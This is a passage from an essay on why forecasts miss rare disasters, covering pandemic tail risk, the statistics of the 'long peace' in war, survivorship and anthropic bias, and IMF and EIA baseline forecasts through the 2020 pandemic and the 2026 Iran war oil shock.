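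Other changes raise the risk. Taleb and colleagues point to the far greater connectivity of the modern world. Marani and colleagues estimate that the lifetime risk would rise from 17 percent to 44 percent if new diseases emerged three times as often, an increase they consider consistent with recent changes. Cirillo and Taleb's original entry for Covid-19 fell below their threshold of 200,000 deaths, but at 15 million it would be the sixth deadliest epidemic on their list. Covid-19 shows that extremely deadly epidemics can still happen despite gene sequencing and rapid vaccines, though one event can't settle how much medicine has reduced the risk.

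### Taleb and Ioannidis on single-number forecasts

In June 2020 Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis debated whether forecasting had failed in the pandemic. Their dispute was about forecasts made after Covid-19 had appeared, unlike the economic forecasts of 2019 that left it out. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) describes how both men agreed to publish statements at the same time and then answer each other in the institute's journal.

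Ioannidis and colleagues cited forecasts that had been much too high. New York's governor had warned that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April, 18,569 people were in hospital with the virus. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed these errors on bad early data, models that assume everyone mixes equally with everyone else, groupthink, and the greater publicity that extreme forecasts attract. They wanted better data and models that also count the harm done by lockdowns.

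Taleb (2020) replied that the forecasters and their critics were making the same mistake. If the tail exponent α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean to forecast, and one outcome is almost no evidence of whether a forecast was sound. He argued that forecasters should not produce a single number, even one that turns out to be correct, and that governments should act early on the known properties of the tail, while action is still cheap.

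His paper with Bar-Yam and Cirillo explains how ordinary uncertainty about a growth rate can create such a tail. Suppose that deaths grow as e^(rt), where t is time and r is an uncertain growth rate. If r follows an exponential distribution with mean m, then

P(deaths > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = x^(−1/(mt))

This is a power law with α = 1/(mt). If the mean growth rate is 5 percent a day, α is 2 after ten days and 1 after twenty, at which point the mean is infinite. A real epidemic runs out of people to infect, so its mean size is finite, but the example still shows the danger of extending an exponential trend. A modest error in the growth rate becomes a huge error in the forecast, and errors on the high side are much larger than those on the low side.

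Ioannidis and colleagues replied that this criticism targets something serious modellers don't do, since they publish full probability distributions. They also accused Cirillo and Taleb of "astounding selection bias". They argued that thousands of outbreaks have probably killed more than 1,000 people each, and that the list of 72 contains only the ones people noticed. The list has no epidemic originating in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV/AIDS. Taleb and colleagues answered that analysts using extreme value theory select extremes on purpose, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics still gave an α below 1.

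The objection that small outbreaks are missing from the data applies to the overall average of 7 million deaths, but not to the estimate of ξ. That estimate comes from a curve fitted only to epidemics above 200,000 deaths, so it is unaffected unless large epidemics are missing too. If 2,000 outbreaks have killed more than 1,000 people and only 25 of them passed the 200,000 threshold, the overall average falls to about 250,000, even with the shadow mean of 20.1 million for those 25. A health official who has just learned of a new outbreak needs something like the lower figure, though it would be a poor guide once the death toll had passed 200,000.

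The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, defended some of the models but agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later evidence also supports the claim about distributional forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. When cases were growing fast in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same.

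A frightening forecast of deaths, like a forecast of a financial crisis, can prompt people to prevent what it predicts, so Taleb and colleagues refuse to judge warnings by their accuracy. Ioannidis and colleagues object that modellers could use this defence to excuse any forecast that was too high.

The two sides still disagree about how much a society should give up for precaution. Taleb compares precaution to a seat belt or fire insurance, and cites the Dutch, who build their dykes for extreme sea levels instead of average ones. Ioannidis and colleagues accept the dykes, which protect densely populated areas against a flood expected once in 10,000 years, but they compare a long lockdown to abandoning the country, or to insurance that costs more than the house. They also ask whether a government should prepare for an extreme with a 0.1 percent chance or one with a 0.001 percent chance. The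 choice makes an enormous difference when the tail is this heavy. Under Cirillo and Taleb's fit, one in ten of the epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths goes on to kill at least 30 million people, and one in a hundred kills at least 1.2 billion.

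## What a long quiet period shows about war and other disasters

The world has gone 81 years without a war as deadly as the Second World War. A trend fitted to those years alone would predict no such wars. Relying on that prediction would be rash, because a short record of a heavy-tailed process usually leaves out its worst events, but 81 years without such a war is still some evidence that they are infrequent.

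### The arithmetic of zero events

If an event has the same probability p every year, the chance of n years without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a war has probability p each year, the chance of n years without one falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n quiet years, a forecaster can therefore reject yearly rates above roughly 3/n at the 95 percent level, but no lower ones. After 81 quiet years, the limit is 3.7 percent a year, or one such war every 27 years. Few people who worry about a third world war think it is that likely, so the peace so far is little evidence against their view.

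A forecaster who also has an older record can add the quiet years to it and get a best estimate instead of only a limit. The standard list of interstate wars starts in 1823, and both world wars began between then and 1945. Two wars in those 123 years is a rate of 1.6 percent a year. Adding the quiet years makes it two in 204 years, or 1.0 percent a year, which lowers the estimate by 40 percent. This assumes that the rate never changed. Anyone who thinks the world became different after 1945 has to discard the older years, which leaves no events to estimate from and only the limit of 3.7 percent a year.

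### The case for a decline of war

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the name "long peace" to the decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly. The psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence of many kinds has declined over the centuries. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how Pinker applied Gaddis's term to the fall in the number of interstate wars. Pinker thinks this happened partly because people stopped seeing war as natural or even glorious and came to see it as unacceptable.

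According to HumanProgress' *battle death rate is declining*, battle deaths peaked at 23 per 100,000 people in 1953 and were about 95 percent lower by 2016. But the series starts from that peak, and the rate rose from about 2 in the late 1950s to 10 in the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War. A forecast that extended the late-1950s rate would have been too low by a factor of five within a decade.

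Pinker accepts in the book that the sizes of wars have a heavy tail and that another enormous war is possible. He calls a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

### Clauset's simulated histories

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether the long peace could be luck. It uses Lewis Fry Richardson's model, in which wars start at random at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law. The data are the Correlates of War project's list of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Both parts of the model fit the data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the power law for the 51 wars with more than 7,000 deaths has an α of about 0.53.

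Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the 95 real starting dates but drew each war's size at random from the 95 real sizes, so the odds of any given size stayed the same throughout. Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| of which 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
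| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

In 62 percent of the simulated histories, some period of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. A peace like the postwar one is therefore quite ordinary even if the underlying risk of war has not changed. With that risk held constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent per century, and the chance of going 81 years without one is about 63 percent.

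The 62 percent figure covers a lull anywhere in the 181 years, but the years after 1940 are more unusual than that suggests. If 24 large wars fell at random over the whole period, five or fewer would land in the last 64 years only about 10 percent of the time. However, people chose the 1940s as the dividing line after seeing what followed, so the 10 percent figure probably makes the peace look more surprising than it is.

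Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last before luck became an implausible explanation. If large wars kept occurring every 12.8 years, it would have to last about 100 years from 2003. Having no large wars at all would shorten that by only a few decades. Clauset estimates that wars on the scale of the Second World War occur every 161 years on average, so by the 3/n rule it would take about 480 years without one to reject that rate.

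### Two thousand years of conflict

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record, which lists 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each. It includes civil wars, civilian deaths and mass killings by dictatorships. They estimated an α of about 0.67 for conflicts above 25,000 deaths, using the same bounded-tail method that they later applied to epidemics.

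They measured the gaps between the worst conflicts, first using the recorded death tolls and then using each toll scaled to the 2015 world population. The table also gives the chance of a 60-year gap if such conflicts occur at a constant rate.

| Minimum deaths | Average gap, recorded tolls | Chance of 60 years without one | Average gap, scaled tolls | Chance of 60 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
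| 5 million | 93 years | 52% | 35 years | 18% |
| 10 million | 133 years | 64% | 52 years | 32% |
| 50 million | 346 years | 84% | 104 years | 56% |

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that sixty years without a conflict that kills more than 5 million people is far too short a time to show a decline. The recorded tolls make their case look stronger than it is, because the average gaps between such wars include centuries when the world had only a few hundred million people and a war was much less likely to kill 5 million. Scaling past tolls to today's population corrects for this, but it assumes that death tolls grow in proportion to population.

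Clauset rejects the assumption that war deaths scale with world population, because it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has also grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. But deaths divided by population roughly measure a person's risk of dying in a war, which is what many people want to know. Forecasters could reasonably use different figures for the number of wars and for personal risk.

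Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500. They write that "present data are not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence", but by the end of the paper they make the much stronger claim that humanity is "as violent as usual".

### Why a missed trend proves little

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller took a similar approach in *Only the Dead* (2019), according to Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel in *After the Hemoclysm*. Braumoeller and Clauset each fitted one power law to wars up to 1945 and another to later wars. Neither could reject the hypothesis that the slopes were equal, and both took this as a sign that the pattern had continued. But a test that fails to reject "no change" may also fail to reject a large change.

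At the rate before 1940, Clauset's data imply about 10.3 large wars in 64 years. A forecaster would have to see four or fewer to reject that rate at the 5 percent level. If the rate had really halved in 1940, the forecaster would see four or fewer only 41 percent of the time, and so would usually miss the change.

The actual number was five, which is too many to reject the old rate but 5.4 times as likely under the halved rate. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now give the halved rate a probability of 84 percent and expect about 42 percent fewer large wars than before 1940. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for a decline, because half the old rate is almost exactly the rate that fits best. Clauset accepts that the rules may have changed, but argues that the change can't have been dramatic.

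### A different list of wars

More data would help, and Spagat and colleagues argue that the usual list of interstate wars, from the Correlates of War project, is also biased. For the nineteenth century, it counts a conflict as interstate only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also omits the American, Russian and Chinese civil wars. Leaving out so much nineteenth-century violence makes the period since 1950 look worse by comparison.

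They used a newer database called Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, whether or not the fighters were states.

| Period | New wars per year |
|---|---|
| Nineteenth century | 1.5 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.04 |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 |

If wars had continued at the average rate of 1800 to 1950, the chance of so few after 1950 would be below 1 in 10,000. Using the 1900–1950 rate instead, the chance is 7 percent, so much of the evidence for a decline comes from the contrast with the nineteenth century and its colonial conquests. The evidence is also weaker for bigger wars. For wars above the median size, the chance is about 3 percent, and for the largest quarter there is no good evidence of a decline. That result is not much evidence of a constant rate either, because even for wars above the median size, which are more numerous, the test would miss a 30 percent fall in the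 rate more than half the time.

War seems to have become less frequent, but the typical war has not become smaller. Before adjusting for population, the median number of deaths per war was higher after 1950. Better military medicine also complicates the comparison, because many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds now survive. The database ends before the war in Ukraine, which Spagat and colleagues judged by March 2023 to be among the deadliest quarter of conventional wars since 1800.

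### Looking for the date of the change

A change-point analysis estimates the dividing year from the data. For each possible year, it fits one model to the wars before and another to the wars after, then compares how well each split explains the data. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) applied this method to the same 95 wars that Clauset used. They found that the distribution of battle deaths had changed for the better, most likely in 1950.

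The date of the change is uncertain. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) lists 1939 and 1965 as other strong candidates. PRIO describes an earlier analysis of only the 51 largest wars that pointed to 1965. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the difference between before and after is clear even though the date is uncertain.

At Pinker's suggestion, Cunen and Hjort also looked at how often the word "anti-war" appears in Google's collection of digitised books. The clearest change came around 1914, when the word went from hardly any use to some. They set that change aside because they assumed the shift in attitudes they were looking for came later. Using only the years after 1914, they estimated that the shift came in 1962, though 1927 and 1971 were also plausible. Combining the book data with the data on battle deaths gave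 1965. Combining them only makes sense if attitudes in books and deaths in battle changed at the same time. Cunen and Hjort call that a strong assumption and warn that weak data can contaminate good data.

The conflict with Clauset's result is smaller than it looks, because Nygård and colleagues modelled wars of every size on the list, while Clauset tested the largest quarter. A fall in deaths from medium-sized wars could produce the change point even if the risk of a world war barely changed.

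Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several changes instead of one, and included civil and colonial wars. They found the clearest changes around 1910 and 1950, with possible ones in the 1830s and 1990s. On this view, the first half of the twentieth century was an exceptionally violent period that ended. The change around 1950 is a reason for optimism, but the same analysis implies that war became deadlier around 1910, and that could happen again.

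### How small wars become large ones

All these tests treat a war's size as a single number. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined how that number builds up by comparing each year's battle deaths with the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. Fighting was about as likely to intensify as to ease. In any further year of war, there was a 10 percent chance that deaths would roughly double and a 1 percent chance that they would increase tenfold or more.

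Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but large interstate wars did not. To test whether this pattern could explain the sizes of wars, researchers simulated conflicts by drawing a duration, a death toll for the first year and a series of escalation factors. The simulated interstate wars closely matched the historical sizes when escalation was included, but never became large enough without it.

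The match is more convincing for civil wars, where the model had no adjustable parameters. For interstate wars, the researchers had only 97 yearly factors from 18 conflicts, so they used the factors from civil wars, made the first year 20 times as deadly and let the fighting escalate twice a year.

If this account is right, a war that will kill millions may look much like any other in its first year. Fewer wars would also mean fewer chances of runaway escalation, so the drop from 1.04 to 0.80 new wars a year would reduce the risk of a giant war by about a quarter, provided that wars escalate as they did before. Nuclear weapons could make such escalation either more likely or less likely.

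### Markets that never closed

A record can also look quiet because records that include disasters have disappeared. Suppose stock markets return 6 percent a year after inflation, but each has a 1 percent chance every year of a war or revolution that wipes out its investors. After 75 years, 47 percent of the markets are still open. Each survivor's record shows 6 percent growth every year, although an investor's expected growth, including the risk of a wipeout, was only 4.9 percent.

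The investment writer Klement cites a study by Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann of stock markets from 1921 to 1996. In most countries, returns after inflation were not significantly different from zero. The exceptions were the United States, Britain, Sweden and Switzerland, and also Germany and Japan since the end of the Second World War. Klement points out that these markets had escaped the worst disasters, such as war on home soil, hyperinflation and government default. This is true of Germany and Japan only because their returns are counted from after the war.

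As with wars, "not significantly different from zero" is weak evidence of zero here, because stock prices vary so much that a respectable return can go undetected in 75 years of data. Even so, the American market is one of the luckiest series anyone could choose for fitting a trend. The remedy is to include the markets that failed, which takes work but is possible.

### The anthropic shadow

For some disasters, nobody can add the missing cases to the record. The astronomer Milan Ćirković set out a simple model of this in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) and developed it with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). In the model, a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact strikes a planet during some past period with probability P. If it strikes, intelligent observers still evolve there with probability Q. In the simplest version, they always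 evolve if it doesn't.

Take 100 planets, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Fifty planets escape, and all of them have observers. The other fifty suffer an impact, and five have observers. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, therefore have an impact in their past. Observers who judged the risk from such histories would put it at 9 percent, when it is really 50. In general, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is

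PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this share gives Ćirković's measure of overconfidence:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Here η is 5.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. So the deadlier a catastrophe is, the less we can learn about its frequency from a history without one.

Critics accept the count of planets but deny that it should change anyone's estimate. Suppose that 100 dangerous planets have P = 0.5 and 100 safer ones have P = 0.1, with Q = 0.1 on both. Observers with no impact in their past live on 50 dangerous planets and 90 safer ones, so they have a 64 percent chance of being on a safer planet. Ordinary reasoning that ignores the shadow gives the same answer, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) or 64 percent, because survival is itself evidence of safety.

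A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the critics. Fifty marksmen in a firing squad shoot at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

The shadow returns if survival is not evidence about P. Suppose P is the same on every planet, and the universe is so large that observers exist somewhere whatever P is. If existing then tells an observer nothing about P, the only evidence left is the clean history. About 91 percent of observers would have a clean history if P were 0.5, and 99 percent if it were 0.1, so having one hardly favours the lower figure. The critics reply that any particular observer is more likely to exist in a universe with more inhabited planets. Philosophers have not settled whether that inference is legitimate, and the dispute about the shadow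 largely depends on the answer.

Survivorship bias makes little difference for most wars and pandemics. About 97 percent of the world's population lived through the Second World War. With a survival probability of Q = 0.97 and an event probability of P = 0.43, the overconfidence factor η is only 1.02. The bias would be much larger for a nuclear war that killed most of humanity.

Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which concerns cosmic events that could destroy the Earth. Life has survived here for nearly 4 billion years, but no observer could have found otherwise, so the paper uses the date the Earth formed instead. If such events were common, few planets would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, Bostrom and Tegmark calculated that these catastrophes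 happen at most about once in a billion years.

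## Central forecasts that leave disasters out

A forecaster who knows exactly how often a disaster strikes and how much damage it does can still publish a correct forecast with no disaster in it. Suppose a country's output grows 3 percent a year, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that permanently removes 30 percent of output. After 20 years, the possibilities are as follows.

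| Disasters in 20 years | Probability | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 1.81 |
| One | 27.2% | 1.26 |
| Two | 5.3% | 0.88 |
| Three or more | 0.7% | 0.62 or less |

No disaster strikes in about 67 percent of futures, so the median is 1.81, exactly what it would be if disasters didn't exist. The mean is lower. On average, output is multiplied each year by

1.03 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.7) = 1.0238

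which comes to 1.60 after 20 years. The chance of at least one disaster is 33 percent, so a government that plans on 1.81 has one chance in three of ending up at least 30 percent short.

The median also reveals very little about the size of the risk. The yearly chance of a disaster could be anything from zero to 3.4 percent without changing the 20-year median, while the mean would fall from 1.81 to 1.47. With the risk at 2 percent, the median drops from 2.73 to 1.97 in the thirty-fifth year, when the chance of at least one disaster passes one half, although nothing special happens to the economy then. (Ordinary noise in growth would smooth out the drop.)

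None of this makes the median wrong. The mistake is to read it as the whole forecast.

### Recessions missed a year ahead

Most published forecasts of economic growth are single numbers. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), has repeatedly checked how often such forecasts predict recessions. His paper *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2000) examined forecasts for industrialized and developing countries from 1989 to 1998 and concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished".

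A later, broader study, *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or 12 percent. Its private forecasts were the monthly averages that the firm Consensus Economics compiles.

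| Date of forecast | Recessions missed: private | Recessions missed: IMF | False alarms: private | False alarms: IMF | Average private error in recessions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 14 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 11 | 4.82 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 24 | 2.01 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 27 | 0.41 |

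In April of the year before a recession, private forecasters expected growth of about 3 percent on average. They predicted only 5 of 153 recessions.

A forecaster with no advance information would be right never to name a recession as the most likely outcome, since output grows in 88 percent of years. Correct median forecasts could therefore miss all 153 recessions. Private forecasters predicted only 13 recessions in April of the year before, and 8 of those never came. More predictions at that stage would probably have meant more false alarms.

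The forecasts look worse if we read them as means. They were too high by 5.85 points in recession years, so growth in all the other years would have had to beat the forecasts by an average of nearly 0.8 points to offset this. It probably didn't, since An and colleagues report that the average forecast for all years starts at about 3 percent for advanced economies and 4.5 percent for emerging ones, and that forecasters gradually lower it over the next 24 months.

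Forecasters also had more warning than their forecasts reflected. Between April and October of the year before, private forecasters cut their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by October they expected output to fall in only 14. They made these cuts in a series of small steps. A forecaster who expects to cut again next month should make the whole cut now, so the small steps are a sign that forecasters were slow to use what they already knew. The economist William Nordhaus described the same habit in 1987.

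The financial crisis is a clear example. In *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, Ahir and Loungani found that private forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before each one. For the 2009 recessions, that was September 2008, more than a year after credit markets first seized up. A year later, when the crisis was obvious, forecasters predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010 and were right about three.

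Mother Jones quotes an even harsher count of the IMF's record, covering 220 cases between 1999 and 2014 in which an economy grew one year and shrank the next. The IMF had forecast none of these contractions the previous April. An and colleagues credit the IMF with six correct calls at that distance, all in the Great Recession or later, but their count includes economies that were already shrinking. Together, the two counts suggest that the six successes were slumps already under way, which the IMF's economists had extended just as they extend periods of growth.

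### January and February 2020

On 20 January 2020 the IMF forecast that world growth would rise from 2.9 percent in 2019 to 3.3 percent in 2020 (Gopinath, *Tentative Stabilization, Sluggish Recovery?*, 2020). World output instead fell by about 3 percent, so the forecast was too high by roughly six percentage points. The risks the IMF discussed that month were trade disputes, US-Iran tension, social unrest and extreme weather, according to FA Magazine's *IMF Trims Global Economic Outlook but Tones Down Risk Warnings*.

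The IMF is hard to blame for that forecast, because Chinese officials confirmed only that day that the new virus was spreading from person to person. The general risk of a pandemic was known, but including it would have changed the forecast very little. If a pandemic with Covid-19's recorded death rate comes once in 129 years, as Marani and colleagues estimate, and reduces growth by six points, it lowers the mean forecast for any one year by about 0.05 points.

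A month later, when the IMF knew much more, its head, Kristalina Georgieva, lowered the growth forecast for China by 0.4 points, to 5.6 percent, and the forecast for the world by only 0.1 points (*Remarks by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva to G20 on Economic Impact*, 22 February 2020). The accompanying staff paper, *G-20 Surveillance Note* (Eugster, Bang and colleagues, 2020), still had world growth at 3.3 percent. The staff assumed that China would contain the virus quickly and then catch up on lost production, broadly as it had after the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. They named a wider and longer outbreak as a risk. Georgieva also mentioned "more dire scenarios" and considered the uncertainty too great for reliable forecasting.

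The IMF seems to have given those scenarios no weight in its forecast. China makes up a little under a fifth of the world economy in the IMF's statistics, so a cut of 0.4 points there is enough to explain a cut of 0.1 points for the world. If the IMF had assumed a 10 percent chance of a global pandemic that would lower growth by six points, its mean forecast would have dropped by another 0.6 points, though the most likely path could have stayed the same.

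SARS was also a risky precedent, because one outbreak that governments contained is weak evidence about the odds of containing the next, especially when epidemics vary so much in size.

### The price of oil in 2026

The Iran war, which disrupted air travel in 2026, also upset oil price forecasts. On 10 February, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast in its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) that Brent crude, the international benchmark, would average 58 dollars a barrel that year. The daily price had climbed from 62 to 72 dollars during January, partly because of tension with Iran, but EIA expected it to fall because the world was producing more oil than it used. The agency assumed that Iran's production would remain stable, but acknowledged that a conflict affecting the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, could reduce supply.

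The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in January, similarly forecast world growth of 3.3 percent and a 7 percent fall in energy prices, and discussed an escalation in the Middle East only among the risks. The war began on 28 February, and the strait closed.

| EIA forecast published in | Average Brent price for 2026 (dollars) |
|---|---|
| February | 58 |
| March | 79 |
| April | 96 |
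| September | 91 |
| October | 96 |
| November | 97 |

The March and April figures come from Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* (2026), and the November figure comes from Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*.

EIA's forecasters could not have known in February that a war would start 18 days later, but they knew one was possible and what it would affect. Suppose the year's average price would be 58 dollars without a closure and 97 with one. Each ten percentage points of probability given to a closure would then have added about 4 dollars to the mean, while the median would have stayed at 58 dollars even with a 40 percent chance of closure.

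The forecasters again assumed peace in their baseline. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the conflict on 18 June, and in July EIA expected oil production and trade to be close to pre-war levels by the end of the year. Then attacks on shipping and on a major Saudi pipeline increased. According to EIA, Brent averaged 114 dollars in September and 124 in October. EIA raised its forecast four months in a row. Four revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of the slow updating that An and colleagues found.

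The same war changed the forecast for world growth much less. By October the IMF expected 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), only 0.2 points below its January forecast. The war probably reduced growth by somewhat more than that, since the IMF (2026) had been about to raise its forecast when the fighting began. Still, relying on the January growth forecast did little harm, unlike budgeting for oil at 58 dollars, which caused serious trouble.

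### Why institutions publish baselines

The IMF and EIA call a central forecast that leaves out disasters a baseline or reference forecast. Its main advantage is that it gives economists the common set of assumptions they need to forecast many countries and markets together. In January 2026, the IMF's staff assumed that policies in force at the end of December were permanent, including tariff pauses that governments had described as temporary. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, assumed that governments would keep to their established policies and that oil would average $95.74 a barrel. Assuming that policies will hold also spares the IMF from publicly guessing which of its member governments will break a promise or start a war.

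EIA's reason was more technical. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, said in EIA's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026) that "to even run our model we have to make an assumption" about how long the strait would stay closed.

Fixed assumptions also make successive forecasts easier to compare. When a forecast falls, it helps a finance minister to know whether the economy has weakened or the forecasters have become more worried about war. A forecast that averaged in the risk of war would mix the two, unless the forecasters published that risk separately.

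Official forecasters may also fear causing alarm. If the IMF predicted a banking crisis in a particular country, depositors might cause one by withdrawing their money. Private forecasters have a commercial reason to avoid pessimism, since customers may dislike it. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* mentions this suggestion, along with the objection that private forecasts are no worse than those of multinational institutions.

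There is little evidence that this fear matters much. If official caution were the main cause of missed recessions, the IMF should miss more of them than private forecasters do, but the two records are nearly identical, perhaps partly because forecasters copy one another. Forecasters also miss booms, which nobody has much reason to hide. An and colleagues found that in years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average, forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low even in December. They think lack of information explains more of the failure than lack of incentives, though an individual forecaster may still lose more from a false alarm than from a missed recession.

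### What fan charts added

A central bank can keep its baseline and show the uncertainty around it. Since 1996 the Bank of England has published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands spreading out from the central path to show the probability of other outcomes. *Forecasting in turbulent times*, by Giannellis, Hall and colleagues, quotes the Bank's aim of not suggesting "a degree of precision that would be spurious". After the financial crisis, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also began to produce forecasts with probabilities, using scenarios to account for extreme risks.

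Unlike a single number, a fan chart can show more risk on one side of a forecast than the other. In the example at the start of this section, the whole fan would lie below the central line, showing readers that the outcome could be lower than the forecast but not higher.

A fan chart, like the prediction interval for air travel, can still leave out a disaster. The Bank of England's bands omit 5 percent of the probability at each end, so they would exclude the disaster in the example, which has only a 4 percent chance of happening within two years. A 20-year fan chart would extend down to 0.88, the level of output after two disasters, but central banks usually forecast only two or three years ahead.

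The bands are also only as accurate as the forecasters' judgement of the risks. Giannellis and colleagues describe how the size and duration of the rise in inflation that began in 2021 surprised central banks, including some that had been publishing probabilities for years. Many readers also never see the bands. The IMF's October 2026 report has a box, beginning on page 25, on the uncertainty around its growth and inflation forecasts, while news coverage led with 3.1 percent.

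### When "conditional" stops being a defence

Institutions can reply that a baseline is a conditional forecast, so a war or pandemic that breaks the condition doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. This is a fair defence of the EIA's April 2026 forecast. Its forecasters said that the result depended on how long the strait stayed closed, so readers who expected a longer closure knew to expect higher prices. Many forecasts of AI progress are similarly conditional on no war or regulation slowing development.

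The defence works only if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand, which IATA had not done for 2020. A condition added after the event would let any forecaster explain away any miss. Stating the condition also makes the forecast testable. In the worked example, growth should average 3 percent in years without a disaster and 2.4 percent over all years. If a forecaster's numbers are too high even in years without a disaster, leaving out disasters does not explain the error.

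A baseline is also hard to defend once the forecasters no longer believe the assumption behind it. In April 2026 the IMF's reference forecast of 3.1 percent growth assumed a short war, as financial markets had expected in early March. By the end of that month, market expectations were closer to the IMF's adverse scenario, in which growth was 2.5 percent. In its severe scenario, growth was about 2 percent. GDN Online reported that the IMF had chosen the most benign of the three as its reference while warning that the world was already drifting towards a worse one. The growth forecast has held up well so far, since the IMF's October figure is also 3.1 percent. But the war was not short, so the forecast came close for reasons other than the one the IMF gave.

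Even an honestly stated condition is of limited use without a probability. In the worked example, a reader needs both the 2 percent and the 30 percent to get from 1.81 to 1.60. In April 2026, equal odds on the IMF's three scenarios would have given a mean of about 2.5 percent, but other odds could have given a mean anywhere from 2 to 3.1 percent.

Rough odds of a shock are often available. Giannellis and colleagues point out that economic shocks are to be expected, even though each one may be a surprise. The economist Stephen Roach made the same argument for Project Syndicate in 2023 and estimated that a crisis occurs every three or four years. His list has 16 crises between 1982 and 2023, or about one every two and a half years, but it includes events such as the Enron accounting scandal that barely affected world growth. World output fell in only two years of that period, 2009 and 2020,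 which suggests a yearly risk of about 5 percent. Two events are a weak basis for an estimate, but 5 percent is still more useful to a finance ministry than a forecast that implicitly assumes no risk.

People seem to act on baselines as if they were complete forecasts. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) found that countries were more likely to have recessions, budget problems and difficulty paying for imports and foreign debts in the years after the IMF's growth forecasts for them had been too optimistic. Some hidden weakness could have caused both the missed forecasts and the later trouble, so Beaudry and Willems used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of the optimism itself. Their result covers over-optimism of every kind, not just the kind that comes from ignoring disasters. But a government that borrows because it expects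 growth of 3 percent a year owes the same amount if a disaster cuts its income, which is why lenders and regulators also run stress tests.

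## Human judgement and scoring rules

The IMF's economists work under rules about what a baseline may assume, but a person who forecasts by judgement can include a war or a crash at any time. Few do, and it takes a very long time for them to learn from their scores that they should.

### Forecasts drawn by hand

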